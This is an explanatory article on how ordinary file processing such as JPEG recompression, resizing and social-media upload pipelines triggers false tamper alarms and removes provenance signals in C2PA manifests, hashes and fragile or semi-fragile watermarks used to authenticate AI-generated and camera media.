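# False tamper alarms from ordinary file processing and the reliability of AI output authentication

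## What authenticity checks claim, and what ordinary processing does to a file

Media authentication means establishing where an image, recording or video came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Image generators have made this more pressing, and Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark their generators' output so that a machine can detect it. Since 2 December 2026 the duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August. The Act names no technique and sets no performance threshold, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of the available methods. All of these methods have to cope with ordinary processing, because people seldom see a file as the camera or generator saved it. Apps and platforms shrink and recompress it along the way, and software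 that checks authenticity has to distinguish these changes from tampering.

Suppose a phone takes a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and attaches a signed record of its origin. An AI generator makes a 1,024-pixel square image, attaches a similar record, and also hides a watermark in the pixels. The owners post both pictures on Facebook, which shrinks and recompresses them. A reader saves the copies and forwards them over Telegram, which compresses them again. Nobody has edited either picture. What will a fact-checker's software report about the two files that arrive?

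That depends on what the software checks. A byte check tests whether this is exactly the file that left the camera or the generator, an edit check tests whether anyone has changed what the picture shows, and an origin check tests whether an AI system made it. The forwarded photograph and the AI image should both fail the byte check, but neither should be flagged as edited, and only the AI image should be identified as AI-made. The fact-checker can therefore learn almost nothing about editing or origin from the changed bytes.

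Five kinds of check address these questions. Hashes and signed records are used to check the file's bytes. A cryptographic hash is a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and a manifest, the signed record of the C2PA standard, ties such a hash to a statement of origin. Fragile watermarks are hidden marks that break at any change to the file, while semi-fragile ones ideally break only at an edit. Robust watermarks are hidden marks meant to survive processing, so that a reader can still tell which system made the file. Fingerprint lookup computes a short code that stays similar across near-copies and searches for it in a registry of known files. Forensic detectors, which need no advance preparation of the file, look for traces that generators or editing tools leave in the content. None of the five establishes that a picture is truthful. *Media Integrity and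 Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that a valid signed record is only as trustworthy as its signer.

### What JPEG compression does

Most of the damage in the Facebook and Telegram example comes from JPEG, a 1992 image format that typically cuts a photograph to about a tenth of its size by discarding detail the eye barely notices.

The encoder first converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which turns each block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average level, and the other 63 give the strength of progressively finer ripples across and down the block. The transform itself loses almost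 no information, because its inverse recovers the pixels.

The encoder then divides every coefficient by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, which loses information. The table generally holds small divisors for coarse ripples and large ones for fine ripples. A quality factor between 1 and 100 scales the whole table, and a lower factor means larger divisors. When a viewer opens the file, the decoder multiplies the rounded numbers by the same divisors, so a coefficient c with divisor q comes back as q × round(c/q), which can differ from c by as much as half of q.

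Suppose a photograph is saved twice as a JPEG, and its original coefficient for one fairly fine pattern in the brightness channel is 21. In the most widely used JPEG library, the divisor for that coefficient is 8 at quality 92 and 15 at quality 85.

- The phone saves at quality 92. 21/8 is 2.625, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 24.
- An app recompresses that file at quality 85. 24/15 is 1.6, which rounds to 2 and decodes as 30.
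- Had the app compressed the original directly at quality 85, 21/15 would be 1.4, which rounds to 1 and decodes as 15.

Two untampered copies of one photograph, both at quality 85, have coefficients of 30 and 15 where the original had 21. A faint ripple with a coefficient of 3 disappears at the first save because 3/8 rounds to zero, and no later step can restore it. Any mark or trace in fine detail can be altered or lost this way. The errors also follow the 8 by 8 grid, and at low quality the borders between blocks become visible.

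### Resizing, upload pipelines and video

Shrinking an image changes it more thoroughly than saving it once as a JPEG. Each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones, so the finest detail is lost. The block grid left by earlier JPEG compression shrinks too, and the next JPEG save adds a new grid on top of it.

Platforms apply these operations in sequence. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, drawing on earlier work on Facebook. The platform converts pixel values to a standard range, shrinks the image if it exceeds a limit such as 2,048 pixels, applies enhancement filters that vary with the content, and compresses the result as JPEG. Platforms also delete most metadata, for privacy, and rename the file, according to *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018).

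Platforms mostly don't publish their settings, so researchers infer them by uploading images and downloading the results. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) did this in *TrueFake* with 60,000 images on each of three platforms. The last column below converts their mean squared errors into a typical change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Platform | JPEG quality | Resizing | Typical change |
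|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61 to 92, depending on the image | width above 720 pixels cut to 720 | 4.2 |
| X | 87 | width above 1,200 pixels cut to 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Telegram | 85 | height above 800 pixels cut to 800 | 3.9 |

Under these rules, Facebook shrinks the photograph to 720 by 540 pixels, about 3% of its original pixel count, and the AI image to 720 by 720. Telegram then keeps those dimensions and recompresses both at quality 85. A viewer would have trouble seeing a shift of four levels out of 255. X would keep the AI image at full size, and if the image had measured 768 by 768 or less, X would not have compressed it either.

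These figures will soon be out of date, and they may not apply to every way of uploading to a platform. Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded through the platforms' programming interfaces. Seven years earlier, Chuman, Iida and colleagues (2018), in *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems*, uploaded from a personal computer and found that Facebook recompressed everything at quality 71 to 85 but left images of up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels at full size in its high-quality mode. It is hard to tell from outside whether Facebook tightened the limit or treats the two upload methods differently. The processing also depends on how the sender chooses to send the file. WeChat has File and Original modes besides its default way of sending a picture, and *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace images to their generators,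 deliberately used the default.

Some platforms change an image file without changing its pixels. Chuman and colleagues found that Flickr, Tumblr and Google+ altered only the metadata of images within their size limits, and that Twitter did the same with JPEGs that were already of low quality. A hash of the whole file then no longer matches the original's.

The enhancement stage is a harder case because the change is less clearly benign. In August 2025 YouTube confirmed that it was running machine learning on some Shorts to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity in videos during processing", as PetaPixel reported in *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). YouTube compared this to what a modern smartphone does while recording. The comparison may be fair, but a check could still reasonably flag one of those videos as altered, even though the uploader did not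 make the change.

Video goes through much the same processing. Codecs such as H.264 also transform blocks and round the coefficients, and store most frames as predictions from other frames plus a correction. Coarse rounding of the corrections can weaken a faint watermark, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out. Services also usually re-encode an uploaded video into several files at different qualities and resolutions for streaming, according to *Rate-Distortion Optimization with Non-Reference Metrics for UGC Compression* (2025).

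Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried to reproduce how Facebook, YouTube and BlueSky process videos. They re-encoded each original at successively coarser settings until its data rate fell to that of the platform's copy. Resizing followed a consistent rule, but the compression setting varied considerably between videos of the same resolution, depending on their texture, flat areas and length. The estimates stabilized only after about 30 videos per resolution. A laboratory test at one fixed compression level therefore reproduces only part of what a platform does.

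People then forward the copies. To simulate this, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) put 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through two to six rounds of sending on eight services, including WhatsApp, Instagram and Tinder. A popular picture ends up online in many near-identical versions of varying quality. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites a finding that the earliest copy online, presumably the one closest to the original upload, tends to give the more reliable verdict. It is therefore useful for fact-checkers to look for an older copy before running any software on the one they have.

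### Three errors from one recompression

Benign transformations are changes like these that preserve a file's meaning. They can cause three kinds of error. A false tamper alarm occurs when a check reports tampering in a file that has undergone only benign transformations. A false AI attribution occurs when a check wrongly reports that content came from an AI system. A lost signal occurs when a transformation removes the mark or record the check needs.

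The Telegram step alone, one recompression at quality 85, can produce any of the three. If the photograph's signed record has survived up to that point and Telegram passes it along, the record's hash no longer matches the new bytes. Software would be correct to report that the bytes differ, but it would be a mistake for the software, or the person reading its output, to conclude that somebody tampered with the picture. Recompression would also break a fragile watermark, which could lead to the same mistake.

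If Telegram drops the record instead, the photograph loses only its proof of origin, but the AI image loses its label. Someone who expects AI images to carry labels may then think it is real. The hidden watermark is meant for this case, provided it survives the compression.

Recompression can also affect a forensic detector, which uses neither a record nor a watermark. Li and colleagues argue that the block edges left by JPEG compression look much like a generator's traces, which could make a detector more likely to judge an ordinary photograph AI-made. Their illustration uses heavy compression, and their training images had a JPEG quality of around 50, so the effect should be weaker at 85. A watermark reader can make the same error by detecting a watermark in an unmarked image.

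Lost signals and false reports need different fixes, and reducing one can easily increase the other. A tool that reports nothing when a record fails to match will raise few false alarms, but it will also miss real tampering.

### Thresholds and error rates

A hash either matches or does not. The other checks produce a score, or can be reduced to one, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the check flags a file. At that threshold, the true positive rate is the share of files with the property being tested for that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of files without the property that it flags.

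The trade-off is easy to calculate for robust watermarks. For a 32-bit watermark, the watermark reader compares the bits it extracts with the key it expects. If the bits extracted from an unmarked image are independent and fair, they are equivalent to 32 coin tosses. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold so that the probability of a chance match is at most one in a million. With 32 bits, this requires at least 30 correct bits, which occurs by chance in about one unmarked image in 8 million.

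If recompression flips each watermark bit in a marked image with a 10% chance, independently of the others, the watermark reader will find 30 or more correct bits only about 37% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 28 raises the true positive rate to about 79%, but it also raises the false positive rate roughly 80-fold, to about one in 100,000. A claim that a method "detects 79%" is therefore of little use without the false positive rate. Even together, the two rates don't give the share of flagged files that are AI-made, which also depends on how common such files are.

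A threshold that works well for clean files may work poorly for processed ones. Montibeller and colleagues followed an earlier study in using a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all their video detectors. On Facebook copies, detectors trained only on unshared videos caught significantly fewer fakes than detectors that had also seen shared ones, while both passed a similar share of genuine videos. (The paper's "true positive rate" is the share of genuine videos passed as genuine.) For one type of face manipulation on YouTube, detectors trained on simulated uploads passed more genuine videos and caught fewer fakes than those trained on real uploads. Montibeller and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold was the cause.

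## Hashes, signed records and fragile watermarks

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256, and always gives the same number for the same bytes. Comparing two hashes requires no threshold because they either match or they don't. Flipping a single bit in a file changes about half the bits of its hash, which is about how much the hashes of two unrelated files differ, so the comparison doesn't show how similar two files are. *Detection of Image Alterations Using Semi-Fragile Watermarks* (Lin, Podilchuk and Delp, 2001) gives this as a reason why hashes are poorly suited to marks that must survive compression.

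A photograph no longer matches its original hash if one pixel's brightness has gone from 132 to 133, or if someone has swapped a face. The chance that a changed file keeps its old hash by accident is one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77. A hash check therefore detects practically every change, but it also fails practically every re-encoded file.

A hash alone proves little if the person who changed the file could also replace the hash. Digital signatures address this by having the signer use a secret key to compute a signature over the file's hash and publish a matching public key. Anyone can then give the public key, the file and the signature to a verification function, which returns true or false. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) gives two requirements for such a scheme. An honest signature must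 verify in all but a negligible share of cases, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly make a valid signature for content the signer never signed. Because the signature depends on the hash, flipping one bit of the file makes verification fail.

### A fragile watermark and what JPEG does to it

A signature usually travels beside the pixels, in metadata that a platform can delete. A fragile watermark hides the check in the picture itself, often in the least significant bit, the last binary digit of each pixel value. Early designs put checksums or pseudo-random patterns there. Fairoze and colleagues describe a version with a full signature:

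1. Halve every colour value and drop the remainder, so that 132 and 133 both become 66.
2. Hash the halved values and sign the hash.
3. Write the signature's bits into the least significant bits of the original values.

No value changes by more than 1, so nobody will see the difference. To check an image, the detector halves the values again, recomputes the hash, collects the least significant bits and verifies the signature they form.

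Suppose Telegram recompresses such an image at quality 85. Take an 8 by 8 patch of plain grey sky in which every pixel was 132 until the watermark changed half of them to 133. JPEG subtracts 128 from each value before the transform, which leaves an average of 4.5, and the first coefficient is eight times that average, 36. JPEG divides this coefficient by 5 and rounds the result, 7.2, to 7, which decodes as 35, or an average brightness of 132.375.

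The watermark leaves each pixel half a brightness level above or below the average. Spread over the other 63 coefficients, these deviations give each coefficient a typical size of about 0.5. The smallest divisor in the table is 3, so a coefficient must reach 1.5 to survive rounding, and almost always none does. All 64 pixels come back as 132. The detector reads 64 zeros instead of the watermark's 32 zeros and 32 ones, and a single wrong bit would have been enough to make the signature fail. The halved values stay the same in this patch, since 132 still gives 66. In a textured patch, rounding errors often reach several brightness levels, and the halved values change too.

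Many fragile watermarks can also show which region of a picture someone has altered, but compression destroys this ability. Lin and colleagues point out that if someone edits a small part of a marked image and then compresses it, the compression noise makes the detector report the whole image as tampered. Compressing an unedited image has the same effect, so the two cases look alike.

File hashes and pixel watermarks fail under slightly different kinds of processing. Converting an image from one lossless format to another changes the file's bytes but not its pixel values, so the file hash no longer matches but the watermark still verifies. The same happens when a service rewrites only the metadata, as Flickr did in the 2018 tests by Chuman and colleagues. Resizing and lossy compression break both.

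The alarm rate for re-encoded files is close to 100% by design. This is the right behaviour for files that should never be re-encoded, such as a court exhibit, an archived public record, or an original that a photographer sends straight to an agency. In these cases the sender and recipient control the route, and a recipient who gets a mismatch can ask for the file again. A mismatch is expected for a copy saved from Facebook, so it doesn't help a fact-checker detect tampering.

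### What C2PA's hard binding covers

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its manifests, known to the public as Content Credentials, use a chain of hashes. Version 2.2 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (May 2025), describes the structure. A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about things like the camera or the edits. One assertion, the hard binding, holds a hash of the file's content. A claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim.

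Changing a pixel breaks the hard binding. Overwriting the recorded hash to match the new pixels breaks the claim's hash of the assertion that contains it, and updating the claim to match breaks the signature.

The manifest normally sits inside the file it describes, so hashing the whole file would be circular. In a JPEG it comes before the image data, and its final size and contents aren't known until after signing. The signing software therefore excludes the manifest's own bytes from the hash. A sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide to the open-source C2PA tools, excludes 51,179 bytes starting at byte 20 and hashes everything else with SHA-256. For JPEG, PNG and GIF files, C2PA prefers a variant that hashes named segments of the file instead of byte ranges. Recompressing the image changes the hash with either method, because both include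 the compressed image data.

C2PA also lets signing software exclude ordinary metadata, such as the location tag, so that a photographer can remove it later without breaking the manifest. Excluded metadata doesn't count as the signer's statement, and other people can change it too. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) altered the GPS position in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator ProofMode Verify displayed the false position without reporting a problem. They want the hash to cover the whole file, with extra signatures for legitimate redactions.

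The exclusion can prevent some false alarms. If the hash covered all metadata, a newsroom tool that only corrected captions would invalidate the manifest of every picture it edited. Even with an exclusion, deleting a tag instead of overwriting it in place would probably break a byte-range hash, because the later bytes shift toward the start of the file while the recorded range does not change.

Streaming video needs finer hashes because a player starts showing a video before it has the whole file. C2PA uses a Merkle tree, in which hashes of small pieces combine into hashes of larger ones, so the player can check each piece before showing it. If one piece fails, the player must keep reporting a failure even when later pieces match. During fast-forward, the player may be unable to check anything and must tell the viewer so. When a platform re-encodes a video into several resolutions, each version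 has different pieces and needs its own hashes.

### Missing manifests and mismatched manifests

A validator, the software that checks a manifest, first looks inside the file. If it finds nothing there, it should try a few remote locations: a link in the web server's response, a link in the file's other metadata, and a file with the same name ending in ".c2pa". If it finds no manifest in any of these places, it gives no verdict. If the metadata points to a remote manifest that the validator can't reach, perhaps because it is offline, it returns a failure code for an inaccessible manifest. If an image contains two separate manifest stores, the validator treats it as having none.

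When the validator finds a manifest, it recomputes the hash. If the result differs from the recorded one, it rejects the manifest with a mismatch code. According to C2PA, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether somebody modified the file or the validator found the wrong manifest.

C2PA tells software makers not to display information from an invalid manifest. Those who display it anyway must warn that it is invalid and should not be attributed to the signer. Someone who sees this warning on a picture that Telegram only recompressed could easily take it for evidence of manipulation.

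| What happens to the signed file | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it byte for byte | Manifest and matching hash | Valid |
| A platform re-encodes it and deletes the metadata | No manifest | No verdict (lost signal) |
| A program re-encodes it and copies the old metadata across | Old manifest, different bytes | Mismatch (false tamper alarm, if read as tampering) |
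| A program re-encodes it and signs a new manifest that refers to the old one | New manifest and matching hash | Valid, with the history intact |

The last row shows how C2PA wants platforms to behave. The program signs a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient" and records what the program did, such as transcoding. A later validator can still check the signature on the original manifest, but it doesn't check the hard binding because the original bytes are gone. It has to rely on the second signer to have re-encoded the picture honestly.

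Processing a file can invalidate its signed hash only if it happens after signing. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) processed 500 AI-generated images separately with JPEG compression at quality 80, a crop with resizing, and a simulated screenshot, then signed the 1,500 results. The manifests were valid because the hashes covered the processed bytes.

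It is unclear how often a re-encoded file keeps its old manifest, as in the third row, outside the laboratory. Kazempourradi and colleagues write that upload pipelines strip or invalidate manifests, but don't distinguish between the two. Documented cases are hard to find, most likely because the big platforms, which do most of the re-encoding, also delete metadata. Such files are more likely to come from desktop programs and content-management systems that copy metadata blocks they can't parse.

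### What platforms do with the records

C2PA does not claim to protect against the complete removal of a manifest, and removal is easy. The engineer Sean Goedecke describes downloading an image with a C2PA manifest, sending it as a Facebook message, and finding the manifest gone when he downloaded it again. This single example doesn't show how often manifests are lost on Facebook or other platforms.

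Goedecke's explanation is partly about money. A manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a company that stores billions of files. The sample manifest above takes up about 51 kilobytes. The photograph that Facebook shrank to 720 by 540 pixels might take up 80 kilobytes as a JPEG, so keeping the manifest would increase the file's size by well over half. To save space, software can compress the manifest, which C2PA recommends when the manifest is large and the file small, or store it on a server and leave only a link in the file. A platform that deletes metadata also deletes the link, and recovering the manifest then requires a soft binding (a watermark or fingerprint).

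Many files never had a manifest. A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that only 18% of the AI image generators it covered used C2PA-style labelling. Camera support is growing. Nikon, Leica and Sony all offer it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that credentials reached millions of phone users with the Pixel 10. For now, people can infer very little about a picture from a missing manifest, but Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that they may trust a file less simply because it has none.

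### Unaltered files that fail anyway

A manifest can also stop validating when nobody has touched the file. In January 2025 the Arizona Secretary of State announced a pilot project with Microsoft and the verification company Truepic to attach Content Credentials to the office's images (Truepic, *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day*, 2025). One of these images validated when Golaszewski and colleagues checked it that month, but a year later the same file failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

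A certificate ties a signing key to its owner for a limited period. Under the specification, a manifest without a trusted time-stamp is valid only while the signer's certificate is. With a trusted time-stamp, the validator checks the certificate against the time of signing instead of the current date, so the manifest can remain valid indefinitely. C2PA encourages signers to add time-stamps but doesn't require them. It also promises that content signed during the life of a pre-2.0-era certificate will always count as valid under its legacy trust model. That promise is hard to reconcile with the Arizona image, unless the tools couldn't establish when the office had signed it because it had no time-stamp they accepted.

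An expired signature has its own failure code, separate from a hash mismatch, so a tool could show users that the file is unchanged but the signature is too old to check. Whether users see this depends on the tool. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation for the open-source C2PA library, the state "Invalid" covers manifests too malformed to read and may also appear when a developer has switched validation off. If a program shows only that word, users can't tell the reason for it.

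Validators can also disagree about the same file. After photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe Inspect reported the signature on such an image as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation.

That image was a forgery, but C2PA's rules also allow validators to disagree about a genuine photograph. Checking online whether a certificate has been revoked is optional, because the query can reveal to an outsider which file someone is examining. Suppose a photographer signed a genuine picture with a certificate that the manufacturer later revoked, and the manifest has no time-stamp. A validator that checks for revocation will reject the picture and one that doesn't will accept it, though both comply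 with the specification. Validators also need to support only one version of the specification, and when they meet a feature they don't know, they may ignore it or treat the whole manifest as being of unknown origin.

Golaszewski and colleagues want revocation checks to be mandatory. They argue that validators could protect privacy by downloading the full list of revoked certificates, so that no query about an individual file would leave the device. C2PA forbids signing software from using such lists because they can be large and slow to download. Mandatory checks would make verdicts more consistent, but they would also reject more genuine pictures that lack time-stamps.

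The study by Golaszewski and colleagues needs careful reading because it covers only version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme, and most of its findings concern forgery. One of the team, Neal Krawetz, develops forensic software and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021 (UMBC, 2026). DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, says that signing products must pass a technical and security evaluation before C2PA recognises them, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products. These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because DigiCert is describing products that sign files, while the researchers' sharpest complaint is that the programme sets no security requirements for validators.

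C2PA published version 2.3 in January 2026, describing its methods for validating data and detecting tampering as updated. Golaszewski and colleagues say that this version adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Neither version changes what happens to a recompressed file. Version 2.4 still uses a cryptographic hash as the hard binding, and Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that it doesn't allow a soft binding to replace the hard one.

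## Semi-fragile watermarks that tolerate compression and reveal edits

A hash fails on a recompressed photograph because it depends on exact values, and JPEG changes most of them. A semi-fragile watermark has to depend on a property that compression preserves and editing changes. Lin and Chang (1997), in *Robust image authentication method surviving JPEG lossy compression*, proposed using the order of two coefficients. If one is larger than the other before JPEG compression, it should not be smaller afterwards.

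### An order that JPEG does not reverse

The 1997 paper presents the principle. Maeno, Sun and colleagues (2006), in *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization*, describe a later version by Lin and Chang that hides the necessary data in the picture itself:

1. The marking software takes a coefficient p from one 8 by 8 block and the coefficient q for the same ripple from another block. A secret key determines which blocks it pairs.
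2. It records one bit for the pair: 1 if p is at least as large as q, and 0 if p is smaller.
3. It hides that bit in a coefficient of some other block, which a second pseudo-random sequence selects.
4. The verifier later reads the hidden bits, compares p and q again, and flags every pair whose order contradicts its bit.

JPEG applies one quantisation table to a whole channel, so it divides two coefficients of the same frequency, p and q, by the same number Q. Rounding never reverses their order, so if p ≥ q, then round(p/Q) ≥ round(q/Q), and multiplying both by Q again preserves that order.

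Suppose the coefficients are p = 46 and q = 30, for which the software records a 1. With a quantization step of 16, 46/16 is 2.875 and 30/16 is 1.875, which round to 3 and 2 and decode as 48 and 32. With a step of 40, the quotients are 1.15 and 0.75, which both round to 1 and decode as 40. Using the same step for both coefficients can never make p decode as smaller than q, but it can produce a tie, so the verifier has to accept a tie whichever bit it reads.

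Unlike JPEG compression, an edit can reverse the order of a pair. If someone pastes part of another picture over the first block, p might become 12, which is less than 30 and no longer matches the recorded 1. Unrelated content preserves the order of any one pair about half the time, but it would preserve the order of all nine independent pairs only about once in 512 times. In theory, the scheme therefore produces no false alarms from JPEG compression and has a low probability of missing an edit.

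The hidden bits also have to survive compression. Lin and Chang's scheme keeps them out of each block's average level, where a change would make the block borders visible, and out of the finest ripples, which JPEG tends to erase. *Semi-Fragile Image Authentication based on CFD and 3-Bit Quantization* (Zhuvikin, Korzhik and Morales-Luna, 2016) describes a related scheme with a simple rule for hiding a bit in a coefficient. The scheme uses a fixed spacing, say 40, and finds the multiple nearest to the coefficient. To store a 1, it moves the coefficient to a quarter of the spacing above that multiple, and to store a 0, a quarter below. A coefficient of 46 becomes 50 or 30, and the verifier can still read the bit if later processing shifts the coefficient by less than 10. A wider spacing survives harsher compression but changes the picture more.

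### Where the guarantee stops

The one-line proof covers one rounding, with one step, of the same blocks, in exact arithmetic. Real processing breaks each of these conditions.

Exact arithmetic fails as soon as a program decodes the file, because pixels have to be whole numbers. Rounding them typically shifts each coefficient by about 0.3, which can reverse the order of a pair. Suppose an app has saved the example pair with a step of 40, so that both coefficients decode as 40, and pixel rounding then leaves p at 39.7 and q at 40.2. A second app saves the picture with a step of 16. Now 39.7/16 is 2.48, which rounds to 2 and decodes as 32, while 40.2/16 is 2.51, which rounds to 3 and decodes as 48. The original order, 46 above 30, has become 32 below 48 without any edit to the picture.

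Lin and Chang note in their abstract that the design depends on how many times software recompresses the picture and whether it rounds to whole pixel values in between. The case is realistic. For the fine ripple in the earlier JPEG example, Facebook's lowest observed quality, 61, gives a step of about 40, and Telegram's quality of 85 gives a step of 15.

Compression can produce pixel values above 255 or below 0, especially at high-contrast edges such as a dark branch against a white sky. The decoder clips these values to the nearest limit, which changes the block's coefficients more than ordinary rounding does.

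The step can also differ between the two blocks, which can reverse the order of p and q. For example, p = 46 decodes as 32 when saved with a step of 32, while q = 30 decodes as 36 when saved with a step of 18. Ordinary JPEG always uses the same step for both blocks within a channel, but video codecs such as H.264 can vary it from block to block, as can image formats derived from video codecs, such as HEIC and AVIF.

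Resizing destroys the original blocks. When Facebook shrinks the 4,000-pixel-wide photograph to 720 pixels, each new 8 by 8 block covers an area of about 44 by 44 original pixels. The verifier can still divide the picture into blocks and compute coefficients, but neither the coefficients nor the hidden bits correspond to those the marking software used. About half the pairs should then contradict their bits by chance across the whole picture, which looks like wholesale tampering. Cropping three rows of pixels from the top shifts the grid and has much the same effect. Cropping by a multiple of eight pixels keeps the grid, but the verifier still has to work out which block is which.

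Lin and Chang's scheme therefore suits uploads to X but not to Facebook. X would keep the AI image at full size and recompress it once, which is close to the case the proof covers. Facebook would shrink the image, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

### The tolerance margin and what it hides

Verifiers usually handle small numerical errors by setting a margin M and accepting any pair in which p and q differ by no more than M, whatever the bit is. With a margin of 16, the verifier would accept the twice-saved example, because 32 and 48 differ by exactly 16.

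The margin also lets some edits through. If someone erases an object by painting over it with the background colour, nearly all the coefficients in the resulting smooth area are close to zero, so the differences between pairs are also near zero and fall inside the margin. Maeno and colleagues point out that this kind of edit is very easy on a document, where the background is uniform, and that adding faint, light-coloured objects can also go unnoticed. This is a serious weakness for authentication because someone could delete a line from a contract without being detected.

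Recording only the order is a further limitation, because a difference of 16 can become 300 without contradicting a recorded 1. If a region is flat both before and after an edit, as when someone turns a grey panel white, the differences are zero both times and no comparison inside the region can reveal the change.

Maeno and colleagues proposed two improvements. They still compared pairs of coefficients, but used wavelet coefficients, which separate coarse from fine detail across the picture. JPEG2000, a later format, uses these instead of 8 by 8 blocks.

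With a random bias, the software checks whether p − q is above a pseudo-random number B, rather than above zero. B differs for each pair and depends on the key. Suppose a pair has values of 80 and 30, and the margin is 16. Erasing the object reduces the difference from 50 to 0, and the pair passes under the original rule. If B is 20, the software records that 50 is above 20. After the erasure, the difference is 20 below B, which exceeds the margin, so the verifier flags the pair. If B is 5, the pair still passes because the difference is only 5 below B.

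In the experiments, the bias B ranged from −1.5M to 1.5M, which is −24 to 24 in this example. If the values are evenly spread, about one pair in six has a bias above 16 and would expose this erasure. With nine such pairs in an area, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 81%, compared with zero under the fixed rule. An editor who doesn't know the key also can't tell which differences would be safe.

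Using an arbitrary B instead of zero loses the exact invariant. Rounding can move each coefficient by up to half a step, so the difference between two coefficients can change by up to a full step. A margin of one full step is enough for a single compression, but repeated compression or pixel rounding may require more.

**Non-uniform quantisation.** With a threshold of 20, the software records each pair's difference as "below −20", "between −20 and 20" or "above 20". The verifier uses looser boundaries because lossy compression tends to pull differences toward zero. In the tests these were 0.6 and 2 times the threshold, or 12 and 40 here. A difference between 12 and 40 is compatible with a recorded "between" or "above", but a difference near zero is compatible only with "between". Erasing the object with a difference of 50 therefore triggers an alarm.

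Each of the nine pairs has three possible values, which makes 19,683 combinations, and the software compresses these into a 9-bit code with only 512 values. A table gives the most common combination, "between" for all nine pairs, its own code. The 834 next most common combinations share 280 codes, about three to a code, and the 18,848 rarest share the last 231, about 80 to a code. An edit that changes an area's combination to another with the same code goes unnoticed.

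### A test with false alarms ruled out beforehand

Maeno and colleagues compared both methods with Lin and Chang's on a natural photograph, a portrait, a colour chart, a circuit diagram and two kinds of document. They deleted objects, moved and pasted others, changed hues, and in one picture removed the strings from a racket. They then compressed the altered pictures with JPEG2000 to between 1.0 and 0.25 bits per pixel, which is 24 to 96 times smaller than an uncompressed colour image at 24 bits per pixel.

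The new methods raised the detection rate by about 10 to 300 per cent at all these compression levels. A 300 per cent gain is a fourfold increase, so in that case the older method must have found at most a quarter of the altered areas. All three methods performed weakly at 0.25 bits per pixel. None found the slightest changes, which were smaller than the distortion from compression, and no choice of margin can make such changes detectable. Detection was somewhat poorer after ordinary JPEG than after JPEG2000 at the same compression ratio.

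These results contain no false alarms because Maeno and colleagues set the margins and thresholds at the lowest values that produced none. This is a sensible way to compare detection rates, since any method can detect more if it may raise more false alarms. But it makes zero false alarms a condition of the test, not a finding, even though they write in their conclusion that "no false alarm occurs".

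In practice, a verifier's margin has to be set before the pictures arrive. The required margin rose in a similar way for all the test images as their quality fell, so a designer could choose the worst quality to tolerate and set the margin to match. But a fact-checker who has only the Telegram copy can't measure how much quality it has lost. The sample was also small. Even with margins fixed in advance, finding no false alarms in six randomly chosen pictures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false alarm rate as high as 39%.

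In a related project at Columbia University, the same researchers defined their guarantee by a "lowest authenticable bit rate". A picture can be re-encoded any number of times and still pass, as long as each re-encoding stays above this rate. This guarantee is more useful because an archive or news agency that controls its own compression can meet the condition. It doesn't help when a platform chooses the rate.

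### Giving compression its own verdict

Another way to reduce false tamper alarms is to let the verifier report that a file has only been processed. Hosseini and Mahdavi (2021), in *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection*, classify images as clean, unintentionally modified, intentionally tampered with, or both modified and tampered with.

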